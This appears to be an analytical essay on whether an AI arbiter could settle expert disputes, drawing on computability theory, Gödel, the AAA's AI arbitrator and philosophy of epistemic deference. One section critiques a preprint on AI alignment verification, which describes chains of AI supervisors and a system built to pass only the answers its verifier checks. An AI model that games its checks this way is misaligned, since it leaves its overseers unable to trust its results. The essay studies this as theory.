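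Yin thinks this is generally true of questions about the world outside formal systems. People can check an answer against independent evidence, but they can't prove that they have missed nothing. Even a mathematical check can have this weakness. In one of Yin's tests, an AI gave 2 as the solution to a problem whose solutions were 0 and 2. Substituting 2 into the problem confirmed that it worked but didn't show that 0 was missing. Similarly, a historian can confirm that one thing contributed to a war but has no calculation that would list the other causes.

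The proposal is mainly a way of classifying checks, and the evidence for it is thin. Yin is the only author, and AI raters who applied the scheme independently agreed only moderately with Yin's own classifications. In a test on 20 mathematics problems, a system with a carefully tested checker got 16, 15 and 13 right in three runs, while the language model on its own got all 20 right each time. Yin attributes the lower scores mainly to how the model broke the problems down before solving them. The checker was therefore often checking the wrong thing, a problem mathematicians also face when they write a formal statement.

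Even so, Yin's three stopping places are a useful test for an expert dispute. A dispute about whether a theorem follows from agreed axioms has one, once the parties agree on how to state the theorem. In most other disputes, only some of the questions have one. Two economists who disagree about why inflation fell can rerun each other's calculations until they agree on every number. They may still disagree about whether those numbers reveal a cause, and they can't settle that by appealing to a kernel, definition or standard.

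## Questions no reasoner can answer, and rulings that end disputes anyway

The oracle was supposed to answer every question put to it. A computer program could give an answer every time, but it could not always be right, even if people only asked it what other programs would do. Other questions can't be answered for reasons unrelated to computing. People often have to settle such questions anyway, and they have found ways to do so without knowing the answer.

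### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. For example, a program that searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes will stop if Goldbach's conjecture is false and run for ever if it is true. So anyone who could always tell whether a program would stop could settle the conjecture without knowing any number theory. The *halting problem* is to find one procedure that can tell whether any given program will stop on any given input.

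There is no such procedure. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set out the usual argument, which goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a program H can always tell correctly whether a given program will halt on a given input.
2. Use H to build a second program, Q. When someone gives Q the text of a program P, it runs H to find out whether P would halt if P received its own text as input.
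3. If H gives the answer yes, Q goes into an endless loop. If H gives the answer no, Q halts at once.
4. Now give Q its own text. It runs H to find out whether Q halts on that text, and then does the opposite.

So H is wrong about Q, although we supposed that H was always right.

Most books credit this result to Alan Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu point out that Turing never mentions halting in it and that he meant his machines to run for ever, printing the digits of a number. He proved that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will keep printing digits for ever. Stephen Kleene published the familiar argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think Turing deserves qualified credit, because his paper supplied the ideas that the later argument needed.

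If an AI arbiter is a program and answers every question about halting, some of its answers must be wrong, and anyone with a copy of it could write a program that it gets wrong. Its makers could add that program to a list of exceptions, but the corrected arbiter would be a new program with a new Q. No finite list could cover every error, because correcting them all would produce the infallible H, which can't exist.

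An arbiter can avoid these mistakes by sometimes not answering. For example, it could run the program it was asked about and answer yes if the program stopped. It would never be wrong, but it would never answer if the program ran for ever.

### Turing's oracle machines

*Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, Turing's 1939 paper, considers whether a quite different kind of reasoner could do better. Turing imagined a source that could answer a large class of mathematical questions, including Fermat's last theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, and said nothing about its nature except that "it cannot be a machine". An *oracle machine* is an ordinary computing machine that can consult this source. Whenever it enters a particular state, it gets a true answer to the question written on its tape, and what it does next depends on that answer.

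Modern textbooks usually suppose that the source answers halting questions, which simplifies the argument. An oracle machine could then find out in one step whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. It could also find out whether the abc conjecture has a proof from the standard axioms, because an ordinary program can check every possible proof and stop if it finds one that works.

No oracle machine can tell which machines with the same oracle halt. If one could, somebody could use it to build another machine with that oracle, which would work out whether it would halt on its own text and then do the opposite. A stronger oracle could answer the question for all these machines, but no machine with the stronger oracle could tell which machines with that oracle halt, and so on without end.

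Turing's series resembles the regress of credentials, in which each judge needs another to vouch for it. But every source in his series is correct by assumption, so none needs vouching for, and the series continues because each source leaves some questions unanswered. People who wanted to know whether abc has a proof could stop at the weakest source.

### A system that certifies itself

The logician Kurt Gödel proved a related result about formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that no consistent system containing a certain amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency (*Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

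The proof uses a sentence, G, which amounts to the claim that G has no proof in the system. If the system could prove G, it would be inconsistent. So if the system is consistent, G has no proof and is therefore true. Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel's theorems*, explains that one can carry out this reasoning inside the system, and so prove there that if the system is consistent, G is true. If the system could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G, and would therefore be inconsistent.

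Gödel's result is less of an obstacle to showing that a machine can be trusted than it seems. An inconsistent system can prove every statement, including the statement that it is consistent. A system's proof of its own consistency would therefore be worthless as evidence even without Gödel's result, just as "I am a knight" is worthless on an island where every fool says the same. Given that result, any system of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

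The theorem doesn't rule out proving consistency by other means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mathematicians can give a proof for many systems that they would generally accept. The proof has to use assumptions from outside the system, just as mathematicians assumed standard set theory to prove two checkers of Lean code sound. The theorem also has exceptions. Alfred Tarski showed that a mechanical procedure can answer every question in the standard formal theories of Euclidean geometry and of addition and multiplication of real numbers.

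An arbiter needs much more than consistency, because a witness can tell a consistent story that is entirely false. A chatbot also doesn't derive its answers from a fixed list of axioms, so the theorem has little to do with whether it is right about inflation or the causes of a war.

### No method for every case, but answers in many

The halting argument shows that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it halts. It doesn't show that there is a particular program whose behaviour nobody could ever work out. For any one program, the correct answer is either yes or no, so a machine that always prints that word answers the question correctly. The machine is useless to anyone who doesn't already know the answer, but its existence means that "undecidable", in the technical sense, applies only to infinite classes of questions.

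A long project on the smallest Turing machines shows how far people can get by taking one case at a time. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked for the Busy Beaver value S(*n*), the largest number of steps that a two-symbol machine with *n* internal states can take before halting if it starts on a blank tape. No program can compute S(*n*) for every *n*, because such a program would let us solve the halting problem for these machines: one that hasn't stopped after S(*n*) steps never will.

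Radó wrote in 1963 that even for four states the situation seemed "entirely hopeless at present". In 1983 Allen Brady published a proof that S(4) is 107, and in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove that S(5) is 47,176,870. An online collaboration proved it in 2024, and *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how. Most of the contributors had no academic post, and some were anonymous.

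They had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. They wrote programs that each handled a large family of machines, and the remaining 13 needed individual proofs. One of the 13 enters a repeating loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, so nobody could have settled the question by running it. Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked the whole argument. Brady's earlier proof for four states was harder to check. He examined the last few machines from long printouts and reported that he was satisfied none of them would ever halt.

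Beyond five states, the work soon becomes much harder. One machine with 25 states halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Another, with 748 states, halts only if it finds a contradiction in ZF, a standard version of set theory. If ZF is consistent, this machine runs forever, but by Gödel's theorem ZF can't prove that it does, and so can't prove the value of S(748) either.

Here a particular system cannot answer a particular question. Another system can, since one can always add the answer as an axiom. But two mathematicians who disagreed about the question would then disagree about whether to accept the new axiom, and an oracle could not settle that with a proof from axioms they already shared. Gödel's work therefore limits which disputes a proof can settle. However, someone has to show that the disputed question is of this kind, and nobody has done so for the abc conjecture.

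### Is "who verifies the verifier?" undecidable?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) applies these results directly to the regress of credentials in a June preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. The preprint relies on Rice's theorem, which extends the halting argument to nearly everything that programs do. If some programs compute a function with a certain property and others don't, no procedure can tell for every program which kind it is. Behaving safely is such a property. Gumbau Mezquita also shows that, under certain conditions, no procedure can tell for every self-modifying program whether its next version will be as safe as the present one.

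Suppose a second AI supervises the first. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a weaker supervisor would miss some of what the first AI might do. A supervisor strong enough to miss nothing would also be a general AI, so the same theorems would apply to it, and to a third AI that supervised it. He concludes that no chain of supervisors can certify the first AI, and that the old regress is one undecidability result repeated at every level.

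That conclusion doesn't follow. The theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer about every possible supervisor. Gumbau Mezquita takes this to mean that no algorithm can certify the particular supervisor somebody has built. By the same reasoning, nobody could have proved whether a particular Turing machine halts, but the Busy Beaver collaboration did so for more than 181 million machines. Elsewhere in the preprint, he concedes that an exhaustive search can check any one fixed, finite system, though the search might be impossibly long, and that no general theorem can establish whether a particular system will fail.

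Another of his theorems is more relevant to testing. For any verifier that checks a finite number of a system's answers, one can design a system that gets all of those right and everything else wrong, like a candidate who has seen the exam paper. But the designer has to know in advance which answers the verifier will check. Examiners who picked some questions at random would catch such a system almost at once, though they would probably miss one with a single well-hidden fault. The theorem also assumes that the verifier sees only answers. When the Busy Beaver collaborators proved that a machine runs for ever, they mostly did so by analysing its rules, which can establish things that no number of observations could.

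The preprint is right that a certificate for one version of a self-modifying system doesn't automatically cover later versions. The simple remedy for an arbiter is to leave it unchanged from the test until the verdict. The theorems do rule out an infallible guarantee, but the disputants need only good reason to think that this machine is probably right about this question, and no theorem about all possible machines prevents them from having it.

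### Questions that more intelligence would not settle

An answer can change the fact it is about. Suppose two economists disagree about whether a shaky bank will survive the month, and an oracle publishes its answer. If it predicts failure, depositors will withdraw their money and the bank will fail, but if it predicts survival, they will leave their money in and the bank will survive. Either prediction would come true, so the oracle's success would not be evidence of knowledge.

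The opposite can happen too. If an oracle announces that most drivers will take the bridge tomorrow, drivers will avoid it, and if it announces that most will go another way, they will take the bridge. Every public answer is then false, just as every answer H could give about Q is false. Hamkins and Nenu quote the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who likens the halting argument to an old argument that perfect self-knowledge is impossible, because if you could find out what you were going to do in ten seconds, you could do something else.

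Sometimes a more exact answer avoids this problem. Suppose that when the oracle forecasts that a share *x* of drivers will take the bridge, the share who take it is 0.9 − 0.8*x*. If the oracle forecasts 80 per cent, 26 per cent take the bridge, and if it forecasts 20 per cent, 74 per cent do. But a forecast of 50 per cent is correct, because exactly 50 per cent then take it. The oracle could also keep its forecast sealed until the evening, which would make accuracy easier but would not help the drivers.

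In other disputes the evidence will always fit more than one theory. Newton believed that space is at rest, so that everything has a true speed. But by his own laws of motion, every experiment comes out the same whether the solar system as a whole is standing still or drifting steadily through space. If two of his followers had disagreed about its true speed, neither they nor a better reasoner could have measured it. The reasoner might have persuaded them to adopt a theory without true speeds, as physicists later did. That would have been an advance, but it would have removed their question without answering it.

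Historians face a more ordinary version of the problem. If two chronicles give different accounts of how a king died, and no other record survives, an oracle can weigh them against each other better than a historian could, but it can't recover lost evidence. Its best answer might be that one account has a 60 per cent chance of being true, which would do little to settle a dispute between two historians.

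Vague words cause a different difficulty. In 2006 astronomers largely agreed about the size and orbit of Pluto, but disagreed about whether it was a planet. They disagreed because "planet" had never had an exact definition and they used the word in slightly different ways, not because they lacked facts about Pluto that an oracle could have supplied. The International Astronomical Union ended the official uncertainty by voting for a definition that left Pluto out. Philosophers called epistemicists think vague words have exact boundaries that we can't discover. If they are right, an oracle might have known the answer before the vote, but it is hard to see what it could have shown an astronomer who used the word differently.

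Finally, experts can agree on all the facts and still disagree about how much each one matters. Suppose two surgeons have one kidney and two patients. The younger patient would probably gain 20 years of life from it. The older one would probably gain 10, but has been waiting three years longer. Both surgeons accept these figures, but one thinks the kidney should go where it will do the most good, while the other thinks it would be unfair to pass over the person who has waited longer. More accurate figures wouldn't necessarily bring them closer to agreement.

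Moral realists would object that this question does have an answer. They hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Slavery, for example, was wrong even when most people accepted it, and those who worked this out discovered something. An AI that had read every argument, noticed every inconsistency and had no interest in the outcome might discover more. It couldn't observe which patient should have the kidney, but that isn't a strong objection, because mathematicians also make discoveries without observation.

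This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that reason obviously cannot settle questions of value. Many disputes that seem to be about values also turn out to depend on a factual mistake, or on a principle that one side would refuse to apply in similar cases. An AI could point this out in a way that both sides could check. The surgeon who favours the longest wait might change her mind when she saw what her rule would do to children.

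But mathematicians can usually go back to axioms they share, whereas the surgeons may share no principle that ranks fairness against years of life. If the AI said that fairness mattered more here, the losing surgeon would need some reason to think it was good at discovering moral truths, and nobody has an agreed list of difficult moral truths to test it on. Sometimes people also disagree about which methods to trust. A realist can also think that neither choice is better. In that case the oracle's correct answer would be that neither is, and the hospital would still have to decide which of the two patients gets the kidney.

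### Hobbes's arbitrator and Jackson's court

Somebody then has to decide without being able to show that the decision is right. Thomas Hobbes explained why in Chapter 5 of *Leviathan* (1651), using the example of an account that two people have added up differently. He noticed that even people skilled at arithmetic make mistakes, and that a sum doesn't become correct because many people have approved it, although Leibniz would later treat accountants as the model of people who have no need to argue. If the parties can't agree, Hobbes said, they must choose an arbitrator and both accept his ruling, or else they will come to blows or the matter will remain undecided. He thought the same was true of every kind of debate.

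In Hobbes's account, the parties to a dispute agree to treat an arbitrator's reason as right because they have no natural judge whose reason is right. The arbitrator doesn't need to reason better than they do. Hobbes had no patience with people who demand that "right reason" decide but mean their own. He compared them to card players who, after trumps have been chosen, want to count the suit they hold most of as trumps. An expert who would accept a perfect oracle, but finds a fault in every oracle that rules against her, is doing much the same.

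Three centuries later Robert Jackson, a justice of the US Supreme Court, made a similar point about his own court in *Brown v. Allen* (1953), a case about the power of federal courts to re-examine convictions by state courts. He wrote that the justices were "infallible only because we are final". He observed that a higher court's reversal of a decision doesn't prove that the higher court has done better justice, and he was sure that a court above the Supreme Court would reverse many of the justices' decisions too.

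A simple calculation supports him. Suppose every court decides correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and each court's ruling replaces the one below. The last ruling will be right 80 per cent of the time, however many courts there are. If three such courts voted together, their majority would be right about 90 per cent of the time. Another hearing before equally good judges is therefore worth having if they combine their opinion with the earlier ones or have learned something new, but not merely because they come later.

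### An AI arbitrator for construction disputes

A limited form of AI arbitration already exists. In arbitration, people agree to have a private decision-maker settle their dispute instead of a court. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, one of the main organisations that run arbitrations, opened an "AI arbitrator" to the public. According to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the AI arbitrator handles construction cases between two parties that need no witnesses. A typical case might be a builder's claim for an unpaid bill.

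Both sides must agree to use the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator. They submit their claims and evidence, then check that the AI has summarised them correctly. The AI analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award that cites the documents. A human arbitrator, whom either party may object to beforehand, reviews the draft, makes any necessary changes and issues the award. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* states that "no case is decided solely by AI".

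The human's contribution is less certain. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* notes that the reviewer may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, but that the association has published no firm guidance on how closely the reviewer must read the parties' submissions. A reviewer who reads a well-written draft before the evidence, or never reads the evidence, may approve nearly everything. The association has a strong legal reason to keep a human reviewer. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, one commentator doubts whether American courts would enforce an award that no human had approved.

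The system learned from more than 1,500 earlier construction awards. This should make it consistent with past arbitrators, which helps parties predict how it will rule, but it may also have learned their mistakes. Omer Er, a New York lawyer interviewed in Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, worries that it will entrench old biases and give too little weight to new legal arguments.

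The loser can't appeal just because the award is mistaken. American courts don't usually rehear the merits of an arbitration, and will set an award aside only on narrow grounds such as fraud, bias or an arbitrator who exceeded his powers. Er expects some losing parties to argue that the human arbitrator improperly handed the decision to a machine. A court that accepted that argument would cancel the award because of how the arbitrator reached it, without having to decide whether the builder was owed the money.

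There is little evidence yet of how well any of this works. The association advertises savings of at least 35 per cent in cost and 20 to 25 per cent in time, but National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) attributes such figures to early testing. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the system had not produced its first award by March 2026. The association has also announced a simulator that one party can use alone to get a non-binding prediction. It plans to extend the arbitrator to other kinds of case, but Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) reports that the association considers the tool "not suitable" at present for disputes with live witnesses or complicated facts, which are closer to the disputes experts have with one another.

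### What finality needs

Finality rests mainly on consent, not on credentials. The builder and the customer could have agreed to toss a coin.

Consent is easier to get before a dispute than during one, because anyone who knows their case is weak has a reason to refuse an accurate arbitrator. Suppose a builder claims $20,000 and both sides know the claim is good. The builder would get $18,000 on average from an arbitrator who is right 90 per cent of the time and $10,000 from a coin toss, so the customer would prefer the coin. Such reluctance may partly explain why the new service was slow to find its first case. Businesses often avoid the difficulty by agreeing to arbitration in the contract, before either side knows who will want to break it. Two scientists could likewise name their arbiter before running an experiment. Courts can bind people who never agreed to be there, but they rely on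 a legal system that most citizens accept.

A final ruling also needs a limited scope. An award about a cracked floor settles who pays for the floor, and it binds only the two parties. An engineer who thinks the arbitrator misunderstood concrete can still publish a paper saying so. People can accept a ruling they think is wrong much more easily if they have to obey it but not believe it, as Chillingworth said of civil judges. If the arbitrator's opinion about concrete bound every engineer, the two parties' consent would no longer be enough to justify it.

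The hardest thing to get right is how rulings can be corrected. If they couldn't be, a ruling based on a forged document or an arithmetic mistake would stand forever. But if the loser could reopen the case whenever she thought of another argument, no ruling would ever be final. Legal systems usually compromise by setting a deadline and allowing challenges only for particular defects. For an AI arbitrator, those defects should include false summaries of the evidence and citations of nonexistent sources, because language models are known to produce both and a court can check for them without retrying the whole case.

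### Why science leaves questions open

Courts close cases because people are waiting for the result. A prisoner has to know whether he will go free, and a builder whether she will be paid, and a late decision can be as bad for them as a wrong one. Scientists can usually wait. The status of Corollary 3.12 could remain unresolved for another ten years without anyone losing their freedom.

Mistakes also have different consequences. If an arbitrator wrongly rejects a builder's claim, the builder loses her money and the harm mostly stops there. Other people build on a scientific result, so a mistake in it spreads to their work. Closing the question would also remove the most likely way of finding the mistake. If mathematicians had asked an authority in 1990 whether to give up on S(5), Brady would have been a natural choice, and he thought nobody would ever prove its value.

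Science does use rulings when somebody has to act. Editors accept or reject papers, committees award grants, and regulators decide whether a company may sell a drug. These decisions are meant to settle what people will do while leaving open what is true. American regulators approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and research on its safety continued. In 2004 its maker withdrew it after a trial found an increased risk of heart attacks and strokes. If the approval had been as final as a court's judgment, the trial would have come too late to matter.

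An AI arbiter could fill this role without resolving the experts' disagreement. Two groups of experts who disagree about a drug might agree in advance to follow the AI's advice for two years, publish their objections in the meantime, and reconsider when new results come in. Both groups would need to think this a sensible way to decide, but neither would have to believe the advice was right.

At least one decision of this kind arises in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute must eventually decide whether to award its prize for the Riemann hypothesis, and the money would be hard to recover afterwards. The waiting period in its rules gives mathematicians time to find a mistake, and they can keep looking after the prize is paid.

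## Whether to replace one's own reasons with the arbiter's verdict

Parties to an arbitration must obey the award but need not believe it. An expert who wants the truth has a harder choice when an arbiter contradicts her, especially if tests have given her good evidence that it is right more often than she is. She could drop her own reasons and adopt its answer, or treat the answer as one strong piece of evidence and weigh it against everything else she knows. Philosophers debated this choice, often about pastors and physicians, before they applied it to machines.

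### Zagzebski and the red light

An *epistemic authority* is a source much better placed than oneself to find the truth in some domain. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski compares believing such a source to stopping at a red light. A driver who accepts the authority of the law stops because the light is red, without weighing the law against her hurry or the price of a ticket. She still knows that she is late, but this does not affect her decision. *Preemption* is the view that an authority's verdict should likewise replace one's own reasons on a question.

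*Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's 2012 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes an authority as something that a conscientious person would let "stand in for" her in trying to get the truth. It can be an object or even a strategy, so the definition doesn't exclude a machine. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) explains that she wanted to show that even people who value autonomy can be justified in believing on authority, including the teaching authority of the Catholic Church. Someone using her own judgement as well as she can may conclude that she will get more truth by believing the authority than by working things out herself.

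The main argument for preemption is about track records. Zagzebski took it from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whose version Jennifer Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes at length. In steps, it goes as follows:

1. On a certain range of questions, the authority is right more often than I am.
2. I have no other information about which of its answers are wrong.
3. If I make up my own mind and then give its verdict some extra weight, I will still contradict it sometimes.
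4. When I follow it I am as reliable as it is, and when I contradict it I am less reliable.
5. So I can match its accuracy only by following it every time, and I should let its verdict replace my own reasons.

Zagzebski also cites experiments in which rats predicted better than people. When a light flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red otherwise, rats predict green every time and are right 75 per cent of the time. People predict green only about 75 per cent of the time, so they are right about 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

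### An oracle at 95 per cent and an expert at 70

Suppose that an oracle gets 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions right and an expert gets 70 per cent right. Their errors are independent, and each answer starts at even odds. Over 1,000 questions, we should expect these results:

| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle right | 665 | 285 |
| Oracle wrong | 35 | 15 |

The expert and the oracle disagree on 320 of the 1,000 questions, and the oracle is right about 285 of those, or 89 per cent. If the expert always follows the oracle, she will get 950 questions right. If she keeps her own answer in a random half of the disagreements, she will get only 825 right. Raz was right about half measures, but he understated his case. He said that a person who contradicts the authority makes mistakes at her usual rate, but this expert is wrong in 89 per cent of the disagreements, which is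 well above her usual rate.

If she weighs the evidence correctly, though, she will side with the oracle in all 320 disagreements, because 89 per cent is well over half. Lackey objects to the last step of the argument on this ground. An authority's word could be strong enough to outweigh a person's other reasons every time without replacing them, and her track record would be the same.

The two methods do differ in how confident she should be. If she replaces her reasons, she will be 95 per cent sure of the oracle's answer whatever she thought before. If she weighs them alongside the oracle's answer, she will be 89 per cent sure of it when she disagrees and 98 per cent sure when she agrees (665 out of 680). The second set of figures is slightly more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.0458, against 0.0475 for a constant 95 per cent. But her disagreement raises the chance that the oracle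 is wrong from 5 to 11 per cent, which might well lead a surgeon to order another test before removing an organ.

Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, thinks that agreement is an especially awkward case for preemption. If a person and an authority already share a belief, perhaps even for the same reasons, it seems odd that she should give up her own reasons on learning that the authority agrees with her. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz, in *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, argue more formally that preemption is false given some reasonable assumptions about reliability.

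In a dispute, however, there is also an expert on the other side. If the two experts are equally reliable and their errors are independent, their opinions cancel out, and the oracle has a 95 per cent chance of being right whichever of them it supports. The losing expert gets 89 per cent only if she ignores her rival's opinion. So when two equally good experts disagree, someone who weighs all three opinions should reach the same answer, with the same confidence, as someone who defers completely to the oracle.

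### When the oracle has read the same papers

An expert and an oracle trained on her field's literature are unlikely to make independent errors. In *Preemptive Authority*, Thomas Grundmann bases his defence of preemption on this kind of overlap. He imagines a pupil, Sara, who hears that Einstein rejected the idea that any two events are either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise, but Einstein had everyday experience too and took it into account. If she weighs hers against his conclusion, she counts the same evidence twice.

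Suppose, then, that the oracle has already made proper use of everything our expert knows, so her opinion tells us nothing more about whether it is right. It will now be right 95 per cent of the time even when she disagrees. If she is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, she must disagree with it on about 278 questions in 1,000, and it will be right on about 264 of those. She is right on only 14 of the 50 questions it gets wrong, compared with 35 when their errors were independent.

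The figure can also fall, because she may have evidence that the oracle lacks, such as an unpublished letter. If she were right every time it was wrong, they would disagree on 350 questions out of 1,000, and the oracle would be right on 300 of those, or about 86 per cent. So if we know only that the oracle is right 95 per cent of the time and she is right 70 per cent, the oracle must be right in at least about 86 per cent of their disagreements, however their errors are related. An expert who wants to overrule it needs to know something about the particular case.

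Grundmann holds that an authority's judgement preempts a person's own reasons only if she has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the authority lacks, that the authority is relying on considerations from outside its field, or that more than one answer would be a rational response to the evidence. With these restrictions, preemption mostly gives the same result as correct weighing does when a person's own reasons add nothing new. Lackey's earlier paper *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* comes close to this position, arguing that we should neither always add an authority's reasons to our own nor always replace ours with them.

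### Authorities and advisers

According to the *total evidence view*, a person should weigh an authority's verdict together with her own reasons. Its defenders include Lackey, Jäger and Katherine Dormandy. Lackey says we should treat experts as advisers, who function "more as personal trainers than as oracles". Jurors, for example, hear expert witnesses from both sides and make up their own minds, and they would have little to do if an expert's word replaced all the other evidence. Similarly, a hospital's ethics consultant helps doctors and families think through a decision instead of announcing the answer.

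Lackey argues that even a complete novice may have something to weigh. Someone who knows nothing about gunshot residue can hardly argue with a forensic scientist, but may still have evidence about how reliable the scientist is. Even when that evidence is strong enough to make deference almost inevitable, it is still evidence for the novice to weigh.

Lackey's main complaint about preemption is that it leaves people defenceless against absurd advice. Zagzebski says that a patient can stop regarding a physician as an authority if he tells her to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. Lackey answers that the patient could only reach that conclusion by weighing what he said against what she already believed about pills, which preemption rules out. She also thinks there are better policies than always following an authority, such as following it except when one is certain it is wrong.

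To test this policy with the earlier numbers, suppose the expert feels certain about 200 of the 1,000 questions and gets 98 per cent of those right, along with 63 per cent of the other 800. Her overall record is still 70 per cent. If her errors are independent of the oracle's, she will feel certain and disagree with it about 14 times, and she will be right in about ten of them. If she overrules it only in those 14 cases, she gets about 956 questions right instead of 950.

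This is a real gain, but only if her certainty is a good guide to the truth. In long-running disputes, experts on both sides often feel certain. If equal numbers are certain on each side of a yes-or-no question, half of them are wrong. An expert who relied on such certainty to overrule an oracle that is right 95 per cent of the time would be wrong far more often than right.

Grundmann agrees with Lackey, against Zagzebski, that if a verdict has taken away all the force of a patient's medical reasons, the patient can't then use those reasons against the verdict. But Grundmann holds that only her reasons within the authority's field lose their force. She can still use logic, what she knows from other fields, and evidence about what other experts think. If doctors ever prescribed 4,000 pills an hour, she would probably have heard about it. Grundmann accepts the uncomfortable consequence that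 a patient in an isolated community, with no access to any other medical opinion, could be rational to believe a physician who prescribed that many.

Still, he has good reason not to let people reject whatever strikes them as absurd. Suppose a rope fits tightly round the equator and somebody adds 12 metres to it. Most people expect almost no gap between the rope and the ground, but it would be about 1.9 metres all the way round. Laypeople's sense of the absurd is unreliable precisely when experts have discovered something surprising. An expert's is presumably better within her own field, though probably not when the verdict is that her best-known result is false.

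### Lange's conditions for deferring to an AI

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) applies the debate to machines. He thinks some AI systems could be *artificial epistemic authorities*, because they are reliable and better placed than their users to find the truth. *AI preemptionism* is the view that the output of such a system should replace the user's independent reasons. Lange sees its appeal, since a machine doesn't get tired and can improve faster than a person, but he thinks three familiar objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is an AI.

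One objection to preemption is that authorities sometimes overlook something a non-expert knows. Users of a machine with an excellent record may assume that it has already considered whatever they could tell it, and so defer to it even more completely than they would to a person. Preemption can also trap people in bad communities. In Lackey's example, someone raised among white supremacists may sincerely judge that the group's authorities know better than she does. AI systems can also influence what their users see, and Lange thinks they lack the signs, such as hesitation, by which people notice that a human authority has gone wrong. Finally, preemption cuts people off from their own grounds for belief. A doctor who accepts an AI's diagnosis without knowing which features of the case mattered gives up her own reasons without learning the AI's.

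The last objection applies much better to a program that labels X-rays than to a current chatbot, which will give reasons for as long as anyone asks, though those reasons may not be what produced the answer. The worry about overlooked evidence is more general, but it concerns how people are likely to behave. Grundmann could say that a user who has reason to think the machine missed something should not let its verdict preempt her own reasons.

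Lange prefers a total evidence view, on which the AI's output contributes to the user's reasons without replacing them. In practice, she defers by default but withholds or reconsiders her deference if:

1. the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the AI;
2. there is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making errors;
3. a comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees with it; or
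4. she has reasons of her own that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

He thinks few current systems would qualify for even this much deference. Narrow medical imaging systems come close when they have gone through rigorous clinical validation and doctors can question odd results.

Despite its name, his rule is quite close to preemption. When none of the four conditions applies, the user defers, as a preemptionist would. When one does apply, she should hold back, but the rule doesn't specify how far, so it doesn't distinguish between being 89 per cent and 95 per cent sure. The first condition would also be a problem for an arbiter of expert disputes, because people can validate the arbiter only on questions whose answers they know.

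Other philosophers deny that a machine can be an authority at all. Rico Hauswald discussed the arguments on both sides in a 2025 article, on which Lange draws. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, objected that large language models can't be epistemic authorities if they can't take responsibility or be held accountable. Hauswald replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective with "Why Shouldn't There be Reliable 'Bullshit Machines'?", which seems a fair question if we only want to know what to believe. Accountability gives people a motive to be careful, but a machine that gets 95 per cent of answers right does so without that motive. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a 2026 thesis, counts Hauswald among the writers who revise human concepts to suit AI, and argues that such revisions do little to answer the important questions.

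### When a comparably reliable expert disagrees

Lange's third condition seems sensible for a patient whose doctor disagrees with a scanner. It causes much more trouble in an expert dispute, where some expert will disagree with the verdict whichever way it goes. The condition applies only if that expert is comparably reliable, but then everyone should hold back from adopting the verdict, and the arbiter can never settle anything. The parties may also be unable to agree on whether she is that reliable without first settling their dispute, just as it is hard to choose judges for Mochizuki's proof without first taking a view of it.

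They could avoid this problem by comparing records only on questions that both sides accept. By that standard, an expert who is right 70 per cent of the time is not comparable to an oracle that is right 95 per cent of the time, so her dissent alone shouldn't stop anyone deferring to the oracle. The condition would then matter mainly when a second oracle or many experts disagreed. If three such experts rejected the verdict, no other expert accepted it and all the errors were independent, the oracle would still have a 60 per cent chance of being right. With four experts against it, its chance would fall to 39 per cent.

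Grundmann's version of preemption permits this sort of counting, because the number of experts who hold a view is not itself a mathematical or medical reason. He notes that 1,000 laypeople who are each only slightly better than chance could outweigh an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time, if they worked independently and all agreed. But if the dissenters learned their view from one another, like the guru's followers, four of them may provide little more evidence than one.

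A preemptionist has a better reply to the third condition than disputing the dissenter's record. Grundmann discusses an objection about the moral philosophers Bernard Williams and Philippa Foot. If one of them had been slightly less reliable and had simply deferred to the other, their debates would have ended and philosophy would have been worse off. Grundmann answers that experts in a live debate usually have insights and arguments they haven't fully shared, in which case his conditions for preemption don't hold. If two experts had shared everything and could tell which of them was more reliable, he thinks the less reliable one should defer.

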